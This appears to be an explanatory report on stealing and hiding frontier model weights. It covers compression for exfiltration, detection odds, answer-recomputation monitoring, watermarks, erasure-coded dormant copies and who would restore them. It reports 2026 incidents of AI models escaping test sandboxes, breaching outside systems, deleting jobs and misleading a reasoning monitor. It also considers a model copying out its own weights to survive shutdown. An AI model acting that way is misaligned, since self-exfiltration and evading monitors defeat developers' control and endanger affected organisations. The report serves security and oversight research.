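For independent, normally distributed numbers, each bit removed per number quadruples the minimum mean squared error, which is 0.4 percent of the variance at 4 bits, 6.3 percent at 2 bits and 25 percent at 1 bit. Quantizers can make weights closely resemble such numbers by applying random rotations, and Kim notes that the best existing codes already reach 6.9 percent at 2 bits. Kim's gains came mostly from choosing where the errors fall.

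*ShamAN-Q* (2026) points out that below 1 bit per weight, a format can't give each weight its own code and has to describe many weights together. A theoretical paper, *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), puts the limit for a working quantized model at 1.58 bits per weight, or three possible values for each. A thief can go below that limit if the model doesn't have to work in its compressed form.

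### Compressing for the journey only

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this freedom makes. Two of the four researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, work at the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

The method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list of typical groups, so several weights can share one code. The model is then unpacked and retrained on ordinary web text and sample instructions. The retrained weights can take any value because the model has already been moved, whereas methods meant for serving need them to fit the compressed format again.

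The results were scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, and compared with those from AQLM, a leading quantization method from 2024.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU, new method | MMLU, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
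| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

In the main result, the smaller model was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and scored only 1.6 points below the original after retraining on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of Qwen2's training data. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining. The retraining had taught it nothing useful for the exam, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

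In the same experiment, the researchers also tested how well each model predicts ordinary web text, and found damage that is barely reflected in MMLU scores. The average loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the repaired model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The larger model did worse than the smaller one. At 1.52 bits, it beat AQLM by 14.5 points but scored 22 points below its original score, losing about half of its lead over guessing. It got only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, which may explain its poor score. At 3 bits, the new method had no advantage over AQLM.

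The paper's most extreme estimate is that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations on this model, so they extrapolated from the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights), which stayed very low down to 0.1 bits.

A low mean squared error can mean very little, because the error has to be small compared with the spread of the weights. If a model's weights are typically around 0.01, replacing them all with zero gives a mean squared error of only about 0.0001 but destroys the model. If the weights follow a bell curve, even a perfect code at 0.1 bits per weight would have an error of 87 percent of their variance. Real weights may contain patterns that allow a code to do better, but it would take a great many of them to keep a model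 usable at that size. The 160-fold figure deserves very little confidence until somebody repairs such a model and tests it.

### Days and the chance of detection

To find out what compression does for a thief, Brown and colleagues built a simple model of a theft. The thief already has access to the weights on a server that answers the public but can't carry a drive out, and so hides the data in ordinary answers to accounts under their control. The time needed is:

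days = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the weights in bits, E is how many bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. The researchers call c the compression ratio, but they set it to 1/32 for a file 32 times smaller, so it acts as the fraction of the file that remains. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft every day, then:

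chance of finishing unseen = (1 − p)^days

The paper's main example is a model of GPT-4's rumoured size, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3.6 TB of weights. With the largest values considered for N and s, a text-only service would leak 600 MB a day, so stealing the weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing them 32-fold would cut that to about 188 days. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. Under these assumptions, adding images shortens the theft more than even this extreme compression does.

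Compressing the weights makes a theft faster and less likely to be detected, because the risk of detection builds up daily. Suppose a theft takes 180 days and the defender has a 1 percent chance of noticing it each day. The thief then has a 16 percent chance of finishing undetected (0.99 to the power of 180). Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the time to about 11 days and raises that chance to 89 percent.

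This assumes that the daily risk of detection stays the same whatever the thief does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sending more data could make detection more likely, and that their model leaves out the work of compressing the weights, which the thief has to do on the developer's own machines before sending anything. That work could be conspicuous. Dadgarnia and colleagues needed 24 hours on eight H200s, powerful data-centre GPUs, to quantize a model with a trillion parameters, though simpler methods take much less. Brown and colleagues' figure of 0.1 percent for the daily risk is also a guess, and a developer that watches its outgoing traffic closely might be far more likely to detect the theft.

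### From small models to a frontier model

A factor of 14 or 16 also assumes that the thief starts with weights at 16 bits, but developers increasingly store and serve models at lower precision. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5 at about 4.5 bits per parameter. There may be more of this to come, since *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that for a fixed amount of memory, a model with more parameters at fewer bits generally works better. Starting from 4 bits, the same methods gain a thief much less:

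| Size when sent | 16-bit file that would take 180 days | 4-bit file that would take 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Not compressed | 180 days, 16% chance unseen | 180 days, 16% |
| 2.5 bits | 28 days, 75% | 113 days, 32% |
| 1.15 bits | 13 days, 88% | 52 days, 59% |

Larger models may compress better, as Brown and colleagues suggest. In tests by Dadgarnia and colleagues on everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.2 points when compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 3.4. But Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B date from 2024 and are hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, so applying their results to one is a long extrapolation. MMLU is also a poor guide to what a thief would want from a frontier model in 2026. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, and Kim's results show that a model can keep its scores on short tests while losing a third of its ability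 to finish long tasks.

The Qwen2 models tested are also dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token, whereas GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 are mixture-of-experts models, which pose an extra problem for compression. Each expert processes only some of the sample text that the quantizer uses for tuning, so rarely chosen experts may process too little of it. *GEMQ* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 54.9 to 47.4 at 2.5 bits, 28.6 at 2 bits, and 24.1 at 1.5 bits, the last of which is no better than guessing.

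Much larger models of this type lose less when compressed. Dadgarnia and colleagues cut most of Kimi-K2.5's experts to 2.13 bits, which roughly halved the file. Its coding score held up, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 89.3 to 76.6. It lost between 3 and 12 points on five kinds of agent task, dropping from 50 to 43 on operating-system tasks and from 57 to 45 on searches through a database of linked facts. Using a broader mixture of sample text probably reduces the loss. The successor Kimi-K2.6, compressed with such a mixture, lost only about 4 points on the science questions, and a controlled comparison on a smaller model supported the same conclusion.

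None of these mixture-of-experts models went through the repair that Brown and colleagues describe, so a thief might be able to compress a model below 2 bits per weight. But a frontier model would be harder to repair than Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers used public text, while much of a frontier model's skill at long tasks comes from later training on data and exercises that the developer keeps private. It is not known whether public text can restore those skills. The thief could also use distillation, training the damaged model to imitate the original's answers, but this requires access to the original.

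Repair also takes much more hardware than running the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, because it stores a correction and a running history for each weight along with the weight itself. For GLM-5.2 that comes to 12 TB, or about 150 GPUs with 80 GB each, whereas eight of those GPUs can run the 4-bit version. Training only some of the weights would need less memory but might repair less. A state could easily afford 150 GPUs, but a small criminal group would struggle to. A model that copied itself out in this form would arrive broken, so someone or something else would have to retrain it before it could do anything.

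The evidence suggests that a frontier model can be compressed to 2 to 3 bits per parameter, with losses that range from negligible to serious depending on the model and the method. At that level, GLM-5.2 would take up 190 to 280 GB. At 1.15 bits per parameter it would take up 107 GB, about the size that O'Reilly thought would attract too much notice if sent across a company network. Experiments so far don't show that the model would still be worth stealing after that much compression.

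### Making weights harder to compress

Brown and colleagues also tried to train weights that resist compression. Compression exploits patterns, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million more tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of its weight matrices. This made the model 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, though the results were noisy and most consistent at the lowest bit counts. In the example with a 1 percent daily risk, a file 10 percent larger would take about 12 days to steal instead of 11. Brown and colleagues measured only the error in the weights, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would hinder a thief who repairs the model afterwards.

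They also tested a defence in which the developer periodically rotates some of the weights, similar to Greenblatt's neuron shuffling. Standard linear algebra can largely undo the rotations, and they restored a single layer easily. Restoring a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might still delay a thief. They rated a hidden watermark highest of the defences they tried. It helps to trace a stolen copy but doesn't slow the theft.

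## Noticing a theft: what monitoring and other weight security add

A watermark is useful only after somebody has taken the weights. Other security measures keep people away from the weights, slow down a transfer, or alert the developer during one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls, and seven restrict access. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and privileged accounts must log in again every hour. An eighth stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Only the other two, the cap on outgoing data and central monitoring for unusual activity, work better because the weights are large.

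### Why a large file gives more time to notice

Sending a large stolen file quickly causes a surge in traffic that the developer may notice. Sending it slowly avoids the surge but gives the developer more time to notice other signs of the theft, such as an odd login. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues add in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that if the theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having once it is complete.

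An alarm helps only if the developer acts on it before the thief has enough of the file. Brown and colleagues count a theft as failed if the defender detects it before the whole model is out, because they assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. That seems right for a thief with half the layers, but a thief with 95 percent of the weights might be able to make up the rest, since the paper's experiments show that retraining can repair a badly damaged model. Those experiments tested compressed weights, not missing ones, so it's unclear how much of the file a thief needs.

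The size of model weights also makes spot checks more effective. A random sample of messages will probably miss a single message that carries stolen data, but a terabyte hidden in messages of 2 KB each would need at least 500 million of them. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 at random gives a 99 percent chance of picking at least one, though the checker still has to recognise the hidden data.

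### Recomputing the model's answers

Theft is hard to recognize because a thief who controls the servers can hide data in ordinary answers by influencing the model's choice among plausible words. The answers still read normally, so simple filters for long strings of digits or improbable text catch only crude attempts.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose recomputing a sample of the answers. The random numbers that a chatbot uses to pick each token come from a formula with a known starting value, called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, an honest server should give almost exactly the same answer again. The scheme has four steps:

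1. A gateway between the model's servers and its users records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server with a trusted copy of the model picks some of the recorded answers at random.
3. It runs the model over each answer and scores every token by how likely an honest run with that seed was to produce it.
4. Staff investigate if too many tokens get bad scores.

Even when no one has tampered with the output, repeated runs differ slightly because of the same tiny numerical differences that can disrupt arithmetic coding. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points where they could have. For Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 0.2 percent. These branching points are nearly the only places where a thief can hide data without being detected.

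This lets the researchers calculate the most that a thief could hide, whatever the method. If the checking server would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the thief's choice among them carries at most log₂(*n*) bits. That is 0 bits for one acceptable token, 1 bit for two, and about 16 bits if any token in the model's vocabulary is acceptable. The sum over all positions is the upper limit, and a real thief would probably hide less.

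They tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide less than 0.5 percent of the data that the same traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A theft that would otherwise take 2 days would take more than a year.

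That comparison assumes the thief could otherwise use every outgoing bit. Brown and colleagues assumed hidden data could take up at most a tenth of ordinary text. Under that limit, recomputing answers makes the theft take about 20 times as long, for example 200 days instead of 10. This gain can't be multiplied by the tenfold gain from compressing outgoing text, because the limit applies to each token and compression doesn't change the number of tokens.

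The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100 tokens in its abstract, but 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, in its list of contributions. At the first rate, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms, and at the second, about one such answer in 20 would contain one. On a large service, staff couldn't investigate every false alarm at either rate, so the developer has to combine the scores by user, by machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to combine them, because the best one depends on how the thief spreads the data.

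Checking 1 percent of answers should add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. The checking server processes a finished answer in one pass, which typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as writing an answer does.

Rinberg and colleagues stress that their scheme detects hidden messages but does not by itself prevent a theft. A developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but would then have to check every answer while users wait. The developer could also slow down accounts or GPUs that produce many suspicious tokens.

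The calculated limit also assumes that the thief does not control the checking server or the records, cannot choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also guard, but the developer can cap that server's outgoing data very tightly because it only has to send verdicts.

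The scheme has a more serious gap for a misaligned model, because it offers no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. An honest rerun would give the same answer. The scheme is also untested on any model near frontier size. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

These delays help only if somebody notices the theft in time. The table shows how long defenders have, from the start of the theft, to both notice it and stop it before a 1 TB model is lost.

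| How the weights leave | Time needed | Alarm after 1 hour | After 1 week | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s link, no cap | 2.2 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Cap of 1 TB a day, all of it usable | 1 day | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Same cap, a tenth usable | 10 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| Same cap, answers recomputed | 200 days | In time | In time | In time |

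Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI companies notice trouble, though they involved models breaking into other organisations' systems rather than weight theft. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the tests connected to the internet.

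Anthropic began its search on July 23 and identified the three incidents the next day, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. The earliest dated back to April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Ladish told Reuters, in *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), that he suspected other leading AI companies had had undetected or undisclosed incidents.

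The first search also missed a fourth incident, which went unnoticed from January until August. Anthropic found it among more test runs with internet access while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

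Anthropic reported in July that Claude had not exfiltrated itself or deliberately tried to escape in any of the three incidents known by then. The incidents are therefore evidence about monitoring, but little evidence about whether a model could steal its own weights. They may also make monitoring look worse than it is where the weights are kept, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

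Coverage inside the company was patchy too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's second risk report, gives the share of internal traffic that automated monitors read. It ranged from everything in one category to 0.02 percent of miscellaneous traffic, and was 0.2 percent in the category where, according to the blogger, the incidents happened. If the monitor samples exchanges independently at that 0.2 percent rate, a run would need about 350 exchanges for an even chance that the monitor reads at least one. A break-in might take fewer. Hiding terabytes in the model's answers would take hundreds of millions of exchanges, so even sparse sampling would pick up many of them, although a monitor looking for dangerous actions might not recognise them.

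The same summary describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee who had started it was using AI without logging or automated monitoring, and people noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. An agent that copied a file would not have left such an obvious sign. In another incident, contractors at outside companies got hold of a key that let them use unreleased models for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic learned of their access, which it then cut off within 90 minutes.

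Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches tests in real time. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning treated the internet as a simulation, and this misled the monitor. A meter that counts outgoing bytes can't be misled this way, so it is worth having even alongside much more sophisticated monitoring.

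### Cutting the connection

Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. OpenAI has gone further and cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training.

On September 20, one of OpenAI's models got out of the offline copy of the web in which it was training by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training until October 1 and had teams of AI agents search for other weaknesses. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the few outside services that OpenAI had kept connected for purposes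 such as logging and authentication.

OpenAI was more reassuring about the monitors in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity. They did find hidden channels through which agents could communicate, and ways out of virtual machines, which are meant to separate programs sharing a computer. Isolation and monitoring have different weaknesses, so one may catch a model that gets past the other.

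OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training with no live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and continuous attempts by the company's strongest models to break out. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, a 1 Gbit/s connection carries 4.4 GB, or 0.3 percent of GLM-5.2 at 16 bits. A 10 Gbit/s connection carries 44 GB, more than three times the size of Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits. This is fast enough to protect a very large model but may be too slow for a small one. The halt also starts only when someone orders it, and stopping a model's output wouldn't necessarily stop an outside thief's own transfer program.

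### Shuffled weights and watermarks

The periodic rotation of weights that Brown and colleagues tested comes from a 2023 proposal by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It doesn't change what the model does, because parts of the model depend only on the product of two matrices, which we can call A and B. If R is any invertible matrix, the developer can replace A with (R⁻¹)ᵀA and B with RB, and the product stays the same:

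((R⁻¹)ᵀA)ᵀ(RB) = AᵀR⁻¹RB = AᵀB

But the product never changes, so it also gives the thief a fixed reference for matching pieces of A and B stolen on different days. That is why the researchers could repair a single layer with only tens of training steps. This kind of moving-target defence also works only against a slow theft. A thief who copies everything between two changes has a matching set, so a daily change does nothing against a theft that takes an hour.

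The watermark is a 128-bit message recording when and where the developer made that copy of the weights. The developer encodes it by changing randomly chosen weights in one layer, too slightly to affect the model much, and adds an error-correcting code so that the message can still be read if some bits flip. Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an A100. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits had flipped, and the code recovered the whole message.

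The watermark test used only light training. In their compression experiments, the same researchers reduced a model's weights to about 1 bit each, then retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A watermark that survives light training may not survive such compression and retraining, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

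Reading the watermark also requires the weights. The watermark would help a developer that finds its model posted online, or police who seize a server, establish which machine the copy came from and when. It can't locate a copy that someone keeps on a private disk or runs behind a chat service, so it does little to make a hidden copy harder to keep.

### Protecting weights in use, and RAND's security levels

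Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can read the weights in unencrypted form. Weights are routinely encrypted on disk, but a GPU ordinarily has to decrypt them to use them, so they are exposed on the machines that serve the public. Hardware can reduce this exposure. Some Nvidia GPUs use secure boot, which cryptographically checks that only authorised software starts up. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the same machine should not be able to read. Brown and colleagues call such features promising but note that some servers lack them and that they may have limitations. The hidden channels that OpenAI's agents found in shared hardware also suggest some caution about relying on isolation inside a chip.

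Hardware protection, if it works, guards small models against theft as well as large ones, because a thief who has only the encrypted weights can't use them without the key.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, which are still a common yardstick. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them by the attacks that each level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacks it should stop |
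|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

They intend their own scheme to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. Anthropic's stronger tier, ASL-3, is closest to SL3 but weaker against insiders, because it leaves sophisticated ones out of scope. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks.

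The company also expects the task to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and attackers' capabilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights may also become more attractive by comparison as the company makes it harder to use a model without safeguards or to copy its abilities through its answers.

### Insiders, drives and published weights

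An insider with access is harder to detect because moving large files may be part of the job. Companies copy multi-terabyte models between sites and into backups, so a transfer that would stand out on the public connection can look normal on the internal network. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses valid credentials to copy a complete model to outside storage. Requiring a second person's approval and restricting where weights can go make this harder, whatever the size of the file. However, two insiders working together could get around the approval requirement.

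A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs to steal only the key, which is far too small for a cap on outgoing data to stop or for traffic monitoring to detect. As with a drive carried out of the building, the developer may not find out until the copy turns up somewhere.

Monitoring and other weight security don't apply to weights that a developer has already published, such as those of GLM-5.2. There is no unauthorised transfer to notice, and the developer can't recall the copies that people have made.

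## Keeping a dormant copy: storage, splitting and survival

The second premise, "Keeping", is that someone would find the stored file. Once the weights are outside the developer's systems, their size matters much less, since even a 1.5 TB file like GLM-5.2's fits on one consumer hard drive. The price of storage would not deter anyone capable of stealing a frontier model. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* put the average price of a 4 TB hard drive at about $240 in September 2026, double the price a year earlier, because AI data centres had been buying drives in huge numbers. The best offer on a 4 TB solid-state drive in Tom's Hardware's *The SSD crisis is being defeated*, a list of Black Friday deals, was $399. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges about $1 per terabyte per month for its cheapest archive, so storing the file there would cost about $1.50 a month, before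 any fees for getting it back.

### What a searcher could look for

A dormant copy on a drive in a drawer draws no power and sends no traffic. A running copy is harder to hide because its hardware, power use, network traffic and bills can all give it away. Buildings that house large numbers of GPUs are also hard to conceal. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud runs on data centres with physical addresses.

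That leaves the searcher with the drive and the trail that led to it. The trail might include network logs from the theft, payments for a storage account, or someone who knows about the copy and talks. If investigators can read the drive, they can compare its files with fingerprints of the stolen weights, or look for a watermark like the one Brown and colleagues tested. A storage company could run the same comparison on its customers' unencrypted files if the developer supplied the fingerprints. But without the key, encrypted weights look like random data, as do ordinary encrypted backups, many of which are just as large.

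Finding a dormant copy is mostly ordinary detective work, and the size of the file barely helps. The copy becomes easier to notice when somebody moves it, checks on it or loads it onto GPUs.

### Splitting the file so that it survives losses

Drives can fail, get lost or be seized by police, so the obvious precaution is to keep a second full copy. Erasure coding, a standard data storage technique, uses the same total space to store coded pieces instead. Software splits the 1.5 TB file into 50 blocks of 30 GB and computes 100 coded pieces, also 30 GB each, for a total of 3 TB. Any 50 of these pieces can restore the file.

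One common type of code relies on the fact that any two points determine a straight line. To protect two numbers, the software can treat them as the slope and starting height of a line and store the line's height at four places. Any two of those heights are enough to recover the line, and therefore both numbers. Similarly, 50 numbers can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial, and any 50 points on its curve determine the polynomial. The software takes one number from each block, computes the polynomial's value at 100 points, and puts one value in each piece. It repeats this until it has processed the whole file.

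If each piece survives with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of recovery = the sum, for *i* from 50 to 100, of C(100, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *i*)

Here C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* pieces survive. At *p* = 0.6, about 60 pieces survive on average, ten more than needed, and recovery succeeds about 98 percent of the time. With two whole copies, each with the same chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. If the file were split into 50 pieces with no redundancy, all 50 would have to survive, and the chance of that is about one in 120 billion. Keeping two copies of each of those 50 pieces, which also takes 3 TB, would work only about once in 6,000 tries.

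Coding does worse than whole copies when each piece is likely to disappear:

| Chance that each piece or copy survives | Two whole copies | Any 50 of 100 coded pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 3% |

Lin, Chiu and Lee derived the general rule in *Erasure Code Replication Revisited*. With many pieces, coding is more reliable than whole copies if each piece's chance of survival multiplied by the storage overhead is greater than one. At double the storage, that chance must be above about 0.5. In their example, home computers are each online a tenth of the time. Ten whole copies make a file available 65 percent of the time, while 100 coded pieces, any ten of which are enough, make it available 55 percent of the time.

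A neglected copy moves towards that threshold as its drives fail. Ford, Labelle and colleagues, in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, cite studies in which 2 to 4 percent of disks needed replacing each year. If 100 separate drives failed at 4 percent a year and nobody replaced them, *p* would fall to 0.6 after about 12 years and to 0.4 after about 22. Between those two points, the chance of recovery would drop from 98 to 3 percent. Unused drives may age differently from drives in a data centre, and rented or hijacked accounts would probably disappear much sooner.

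Splitting also creates more hiding places that someone could find. If each has a 2 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that someone finds at least one is 4 percent for two drives and 87 percent for 100 pieces. A single encrypted piece reveals little, but its owner or the account that paid for it may lead to others. But a searcher would have to find 51 of the 100 pieces to destroy the copy.

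### When many pieces disappear at once

The 98 percent figure assumes that the pieces are lost independently, so the number of independent holders matters more than the number of pieces. Suppose one provider holds all 100 pieces and has a 40 percent chance of deleting everything. Each piece still has a 60 percent chance of surviving, but the pieces survive or are lost together, so the chance of recovery is also 60 percent, the same as for one drive. Spreading the pieces evenly over ten independent providers raises it to 83 percent, slightly below the chance with two whole copies at two providers.

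In 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in this way. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff had left one setting blank when they set up the private cloud, so the system gave it a one-year term and deleted it across two zones when the year ended, without warning UniSuper. UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups outside the deleted system. Google Cloud mentions backups in its own separate storage service, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription* mentions others with a different provider.

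Physical damage can also affect several sites at once. AWS divides each region into separate data centres, called availability zones, that are meant to back one another up. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 that Kahn describes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that AWS told affected customers to restore their systems from remote backups.

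Smaller failures cluster too. Ford and colleagues studied Google's storage for a year and found that 37 percent of the failures they counted came in bursts affecting at least two machines. Nath, Yu and colleagues, in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, replayed real failures from three networks to compare four whole copies with a code that needs any 8 of 16 pieces. If failures were independent, the code would leave data unavailable about 30 times less often than the four copies. With the correlated failures, the code left data unavailable about 100 times more often than the copies, though it used half as much storage. Most of the failures in both studies were temporary, and temporary failures matter less to someone who can wait a week for a file. Permanent losses can cluster for the same reasons, such as software bugs, attacks and human mistakes.

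The most discouraging and least rigorous evidence comes from Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who worked on Tahoe-LAFS, a program that spreads coded pieces of a file over many servers, often as ten pieces of which any three can restore the file. In *erasure coding makes files more fragile, not less*, Wilcox-O'Hearn (2012) guessed that about 90 percent of all files ever stored this way had died. He left out the customers of one company that had gone out of business, and including them would have made the figure worse. He blamed the false confidence that erasure-coding calculations inspire, and advised people who care about their files to concentrate on monitoring.

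That advice is awkward for anyone hiding a copy, because maintaining the pieces leaves a trail. Monitoring means repeatedly contacting every place that holds a piece, and repairs take far more traffic. With a standard code, replacing one lost 30 GB piece means reading 50 others, or 1.5 TB. If the keeper avoids this traffic by leaving the pieces alone, they decay.

### Who would restore it

Even a perfectly preserved copy does nothing by itself. Someone or something has to know where it is, hold the key if it is encrypted, find suitable hardware, and start it with software that can run that model. Roughly:

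chance that the backup works = chance the file is recoverable × chance that someone able and willing to restore it remains × chance that they get it running

If each of the last two chances is 50 percent, the overall chance is about 25 percent with coded pieces and 21 percent with two whole copies. Better storage therefore makes little difference when the restorer is the most likely point of failure.

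This is a minor problem for a human thief, who can restore the copy. But a model that copies out its weights and is then shut down needs an accomplice to restore it. Users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that a popular model could find people willing to help. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* recounts how OpenAI reversed its first attempt to retire GPT-4o after a backlash from users, then removed the model from ChatGPT six months later. Those users had no weights to restore, so they could only appeal to the company.

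Software meant to restart a dormant copy has to be running somewhere, so it can't be as hard to detect as a drive in a drawer. A simple program on a cheap computer would attract little attention, but it would still have to get access to GPUs to run the model. Another running copy of the model might be more capable but also easier to find.

A backup also loses value as newer models appear. Anthropic released seven models in its Opus line in roughly fifteen months, by AI Central's count, and retired Opus 4.1 less than a year after its release. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists December 11, 2026 as the date OpenAI removes its original GPT-5 models from its service for software developers. Retirement dates somewhat exaggerate how fast models age, because companies also retire models that still work well to free up computing power. A stored model keeps its abilities but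 loses its lead over its rivals, and if someone wants to use it to break into computer systems, the defenders may by then have better models. Age matters least to someone who wants to preserve that particular model.

### Copies that nobody has to hide

Publishing a model's weights makes it easy to back up. Anyone with enough disk space can openly keep a copy of GLM-5.2, for example, and no developer can retire a model that people run on their own servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post quoted in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* that such models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

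Developers can keep archives of their closed models too. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover experimental models that meet neither condition. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

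Anthropic calls preserving model weights a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping old models available to users costs much more, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, so the company still retires them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, as an exception, kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for every future model.

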